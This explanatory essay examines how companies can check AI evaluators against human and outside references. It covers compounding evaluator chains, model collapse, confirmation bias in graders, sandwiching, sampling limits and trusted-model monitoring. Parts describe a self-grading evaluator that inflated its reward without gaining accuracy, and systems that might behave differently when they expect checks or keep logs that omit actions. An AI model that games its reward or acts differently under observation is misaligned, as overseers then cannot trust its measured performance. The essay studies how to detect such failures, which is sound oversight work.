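Suppose the company that grades 100,000 answers a month has people certify an evaluator that agrees with them on 95 percent of answers. It then certifies a second evaluator against the first, a third against the second, and so on up to a fifth, and each agrees with the one before on 95 percent of answers. If the disagreements are independent and none corrects an earlier error, the fifth evaluator agrees with people on only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77 percent, of answers.

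| | Each certified by the one before | Each certified by people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement measured at every check | 95% | 95% |
| Fifth evaluator's agreement with people | 77% | 95% |
| Its wrong verdicts per month | about 23,000 | 5,000 |

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the 77 percent figure is slightly too low, because two disagreements on the same answer cancel out. The corrected figure is about 80 percent. If the disagreements are not independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent, and the company can't narrow that range using the five certificates.

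The chain doesn't even save much money, because the company can test all five evaluators on the same 300 human-graded answers.

A shared error is harder to notice than a compounding one. If all five evaluators use a rubric with the retailer's old 60-day refund period, they will agree about refunds and all be wrong. Adding a sixth with the same rubric would make the result look more reliable without correcting the error.

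#### An evaluator that trains itself

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced a shared error. The evaluator marks an answer against a list of rules, giving its reasons and a YES or NO for each rule. A copy of the evaluator then grades that marking, and this grade is the only reward in training. The copy receives the evaluator's new weights after every step, so the two remain the same model.

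In one version, the copy also answered YES or NO to whether each verdict was correct. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the evaluator's accuracy stayed at 0.73. Training had made the model more likely to write YES in both roles, so the copy approved more verdicts. In another version, the copy gave a single score from 0 to 4. The reward rose again, but accuracy also rose, from 0.72 to 0.79.

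The reward alone would not have told the researchers which version was working. They knew because they had kept 100 prompts with human-verified verdicts out of the training reward. They also used these prompts to decide which version of the evaluator to keep, with the index

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}$$

Here *A* is the evaluator's accuracy on the human-verified rules, and *e* is the average error in the copy's scores, as a share of the scale. The copy's error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and either score in a pair can be wrong. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the index pointed to a version from around step 130.

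| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | Version the index chose | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the human-verified rules | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all rules for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Agreement with physicians on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The evaluator's accuracy on the human-verified rules was still rising at the end, although its performance elsewhere had already fallen, so an ordinary pass mark on those rules would have favoured the worse version. The copy's scores gave the warning, because they had become less accurate after about step 130. A company with several layers of AI evaluators should therefore compare every layer with human verdicts, not just the one that grades the work.

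The result is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the index at its peak ran from 0.69 to 0.80, so 100 prompts could only roughly identify the best version. Two other models declined much less by the end of training. A language model also drafted the "human-verified" verdicts before people checked them, which may have biased the verdicts towards the AI.

### What a system's own record cannot settle

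Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a general argument for outside information in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They use "anchor" to mean any point at which reference information or human-authorised standards enter an autonomous system, a broader idea than an anchor set.

Suppose a system's complete record could be the same whether the system is still pursuing the goal its owners set or has drifted from it. A monitor that reads only that record will give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help.

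Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bibliography entry. A complete entry with authors, title and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, and only a literature search can determine whether it does. Likewise, in the refund example, the conversation in which a chatbot promises 60 days is identical before and after the policy changes.

The proof is short because its assumptions do most of the work:

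- Two such worlds must both be possible. Li and colleagues say that this has to be established for each deployment, and that having a goal set from outside is not enough to establish it.
- The monitor must learn about the world only through the record. If an evaluator can look up the current refund policy, the two refund cases no longer look the same to it.
- To "certify" means to be right in every permitted case. A monitor that is right 99 percent of the time is compatible with the proof.

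The proof does not require the outside reference to be a person, so the literature search could be a database query. It also does not require the monitor to be a computer, so the argument applies to human monitors too. A grader who reads only the chatbot's conversation cannot know that the refund period has changed, so the company's graders also need the current policy and the customer's order history.

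Another theorem in the paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a separate argument would be needed to show that people can do what the algorithm cannot. Their case for human judgement is mainly about authority. If a system is supposed to serve people, people or their institutions must decide its goal and when to change it. That is a reason for people to set the rubric, but it doesn't show that they are the best graders.

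#### How far apart the checks can be

The paper also has a rule for spacing checks within a long task. Let *p* be the probability that each step is correct, given that all earlier steps were. A run of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*<sup>L</sup>. If the owner wants that probability to be at least *t*, the longest permitted run is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln t}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

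With *p* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, this gives 13 steps, because 0.95<sup>13</sup> is 0.51 and 0.95<sup>14</sup> is 0.49. A target of 0.5 is lenient, since almost half of the runs could contain an error by the time of the check. Raising the target to 0.9 cuts the run to two steps, while raising *p* to 0.99 with the target still at 0.5 extends it to 68. The company could apply the same formula to its chain of evaluators and allow four links before people check again, which would keep at least 80 percent of answers free of any disagreement.

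The company can set this limit only if it knows *p*, which requires comparing the system with a trusted reference. If the company believes *p* is 0.95 but it is really 0.90, the limit should be 6 steps instead of 13, and a 13-step run may be free of errors only 25 percent of the time. If the evaluator's accuracy drifts, the old value of *p* becomes wrong, so the company needs a recent check to decide how long it can wait before the next one.

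### Models trained on their own output

Research on training offers more evidence about what happens to a loop that receives no outside information. Most of it concerns models that generate text or images, so it applies to evaluators only by analogy.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and produced some text that the first model never would have. The researchers call this model collapse.

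When each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first. If one text in 1,000 covers some topic and each generation learns from 1,000 texts, the topic has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next dataset. Once it is gone, later generations cannot recover it without outside data. A series of evaluators trained on one another's verdicts could lose the ability to recognize an unusual kind of bad answer in the same way.

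When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. But they also trained those models for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text. Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that both quality and diversity decline in loops where models train on model-generated data, according to *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024). *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that researchers have prevented the decline by adding fresh real data or using an outside verifier to select the synthetic data.

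#### Keeping the old data

Fresh data may not always be necessary. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The error on real stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

They also explain this mathematically for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error (the limit of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …).

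GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so the reference that kept the loop stable came from outside the loop but not from humans.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this result. It finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed dataset with an equally large one that is entirely real. A model can be stable and still be worse than it would have been with real data alone. *Position* (2025) adds that a fixed share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models trained on accumulating data can remain accurate as the real share vanishes,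 but only under certain statistical assumptions, without which collapse can be arbitrarily fast.

#### Inheriting the verifier's errors

An outside verifier can improve a model trained on its own output as well as prevent collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a loop in which a person or a better model accepts or rejects each synthetic item before training. They started an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on the most convincing tenth of its own output. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed.

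Their theory explains the reversal with a linear model in which each round multiplies the distance between the trained model and the verifier's beliefs by a factor ρ below 1, apart from noise. If ρ is 0.9, about 12 percent of the distance is left after 20 rounds. A stricter verifier speeds this up without changing where the model ends up. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve for several rounds and then move away from the truth.

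An evaluator tuned on human verdicts can pick up the graders' mistakes. If a company's graders overlook wrong medicine doses, and the company adjusts its evaluator every quarter to match them, the evaluator will probably learn to overlook the doses too, even as its agreement with the graders rises.

The more recent *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines verified loops that add no real data after the start. It cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data produced a better model than training on the full human-written dataset. These results support the second premise, that outside information is needed, but they don't show that it has to come from people.

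### Work that people cannot grade unaided

Human verdicts are useful as outside information only if they are mostly right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are, using questions that most people cannot answer about contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75 percent of them.

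In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, still significantly below the chatbot's own 75 percent, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of the participants also read arguments the AI had written for both answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

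The other study gave people much more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% |
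| People who also had its research list | 73% |
| Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer | 73% |

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

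Suppose the company tested an evaluator against graders like these, who are right 73 percent of the time. A perfect evaluator would agree with them on 73 percent of questions. An evaluator that made exactly the same mistakes as the graders would agree with them on 100 percent, so it would score far higher against the human baseline than the perfect one.

Hiding the evaluator's verdict would not solve this problem, because graders still have to read the answer they are grading, and a confident, well-argued wrong answer can mislead them just as GPT-4's did. They could instead work out their own answer before reading the system's. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer were no more accurate on average, but it could not have caused their mistakes. Two of them got nearly 90 percent right, more than any of the 106 others. Ten people are too few to show that this method works, but their results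 suggest that choosing the right graders may matter more than giving them AI help.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

#### Combining human and AI ratings

Google DeepMind has had more success with a task on which people and AI tend to make different mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of judgements that matched the most common one.

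The researchers accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62 percent. Crowd workers rated the other 280 sentences.

| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Majority of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the 280 who saw its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

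The combination worked because people were better than the AI on the sentences they received, although they were worse overall. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which both Recchia's and Jain's teams cite. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI. The measured gain may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure it.

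The kind of help people received also affected their ratings. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations made their ratings more accurate when the AI was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led people to adopt its errors.

In a later round, the search results and quotations that had helped raters before no longer made a significant difference. Individual unaided raters had by then improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy, apparently through practice. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A company that gives its graders an AI tool should therefore test from time to time whether it still helps them. If the graders are providing a human baseline, the tool should also use a different model from the evaluator, because evidence selected by the evaluator could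 hide its own mistakes.

Having people check only the cases the AI is uncertain about cannot replace checking a random sample. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about. Crowd workers' ratings could not correct those 125 or so in the combined system. The researchers could measure them only because more careful raters had labelled every sentence.

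### Testing oversight where the answer is known

If ordinary graders are unreliable on difficult work, a company can still measure how unreliable they are. One method is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the AI is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts then check the results. This simulates a future in which nobody is more capable than the AI, but the experiment still includes people who know the right answers.

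In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported an encouraging test in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Many may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

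Answering the questions one knows and accepting the AI's answers to the rest helps less as the AI improves. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions, and the AI is right 60 percent of the time on known and unknown questions alike. Together they reach 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72 percent, a gain of 12 points over the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95 percent, they reach 96.5 percent, a gain of only 1.5 points. This strategy doesn't teach the person to recognise wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

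#### From easy items to hard ones

A company can also check its evaluator only on the answers people can grade, but then it has to assume that the evaluator does about as well on the rest. Suppose graders can reliably judge 70 percent of the answers, and the evaluator is right on 95 percent of those. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5 percent, if it is wrong on every answer they can't reliably judge, to 96.5 percent, if it is right on all of them. Checking more of the answers that graders can judge would not narrow that range.

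In the DeepMind figures, the AI rater was right on about 92 percent of the sentences it was confident about and 60.5 percent of the others. A company that had checked it only on the sentences it was confident about would have badly overestimated its accuracy on the rest.

The company can narrow the gap in several ways, though none closes it. It can sort the gradable answers by difficulty and see whether accuracy falls as they get harder. It can pay specialists to spend a day each on a few of the hardest answers. It can also insert an error into difficult work known to be correct, such as a long proof, and see whether the evaluator finds it. However, planted errors may be easier to find than a capable AI's own mistakes. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve from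 scratch.

When work is beyond the ability of the best specialists, a human baseline cannot directly establish the evaluator's accuracy. People can still check parts of the work or its consequences, but judging the whole from those checks requires an assumption.

### When a sample is not enough

Even perfect graders see only the answers in their sample. Detecting rare failures can require samples of thousands, and sampling offers almost no protection against a single disastrous verdict. If the company samples 300 of its 100,000 answers each month, any particular answer has a 0.3 percent chance of being included. A type of failure would have to occur about 230 times in a month for the sample to have an even chance of including one case. Li and colleagues therefore recommend additional checks before any serious, irreversible action.

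Another problem is that a system may behave differently when it expects to be checked. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, discussing the DeepMind study online, warn that systems that come to understand their situation could act differently in use than in training. Test items might then show only how the system behaves on test items. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system can also learn in training to take extra care with a certain format.

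The company can reply by sampling real work at random, without notice, after the system has finished it. The system cannot give those items special treatment if nothing distinguishes them from the rest when it does the work. This is a strong defence against a system that does well on tests and badly elsewhere, but it has limits:

- A system may behave well except in a rare situation, which the sample will probably miss.
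- The graders may not recognise a failure when they see one, especially in work they could not have done themselves.
- They may have to rely on a log that the system wrote. If the log leaves out an action, reading it more carefully will not reveal the action.
- The check comes after the fact, so it can limit further harm but not prevent the first instance.

Targeted checks can help with the first of these. Li and colleagues describe experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which using a weaker, trusted model and a few human audits to oversee a stronger, untrusted model improved safety. The company could have a trusted model choose 150 suspicious answers, and could draw the other 150 at random in case the model misses some kinds of failure.

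### Where proofs, tests and outcomes do better

Some sources of outside information are more reliable than people. A proof checker, which is software that verifies every step of a formal proof, won't miss a gap through fatigue, as a human reader might. A payment record is better evidence of whether a refund arrived than a grader's opinion of the chatbot's promise. Where such references exist, requiring a human baseline for every verdict would add cost and could make the result worse. In the DeepMind study, an AI with web access was more accurate than the majority of ordinary raters.

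Li and colleagues accept much of this. They say that tasks such as proof checking, compiling software and reconciling payments can need almost no checks during operation. People still have to check that the specification matches what they want. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure the statement means what its readers think it means, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

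Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. A system trained to pass them may pass without doing the job, as with any score that becomes a training target. Later outcomes are hard to use for the same reason as in medicine, which is that the data has gaps and arrives late.

The company can combine these references. Suppose 60,000 of its monthly answers concern the status of an order, which software can compare with the order database. People could then give all 300 of their verdicts on the other 40,000 answers, instead of about 120. That would reduce the margin of error for those answers by more than a third without requiring more verdicts. They should still look at a few order-status answers, because an answer can match the database but fail to address the customer's question.

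A more radical objection is that AI could replace human judgement even about values. In the online discussion of the DeepMind study, a commenter argued that people are inconsistent, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not have to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that some human input would be needed to test the predictions. They agreed that people could do less once the AI had proved reliable, but expected some checking to continue because values change and systems can drift.

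The commenter is probably right that the committee does not need to meet for every decision. But an AI that predicts the committee's verdicts is also an AI evaluator. To test it, the company would have to have the real committee decide a random sample of cases without seeing the predictions, and repeat the test as members' views change.
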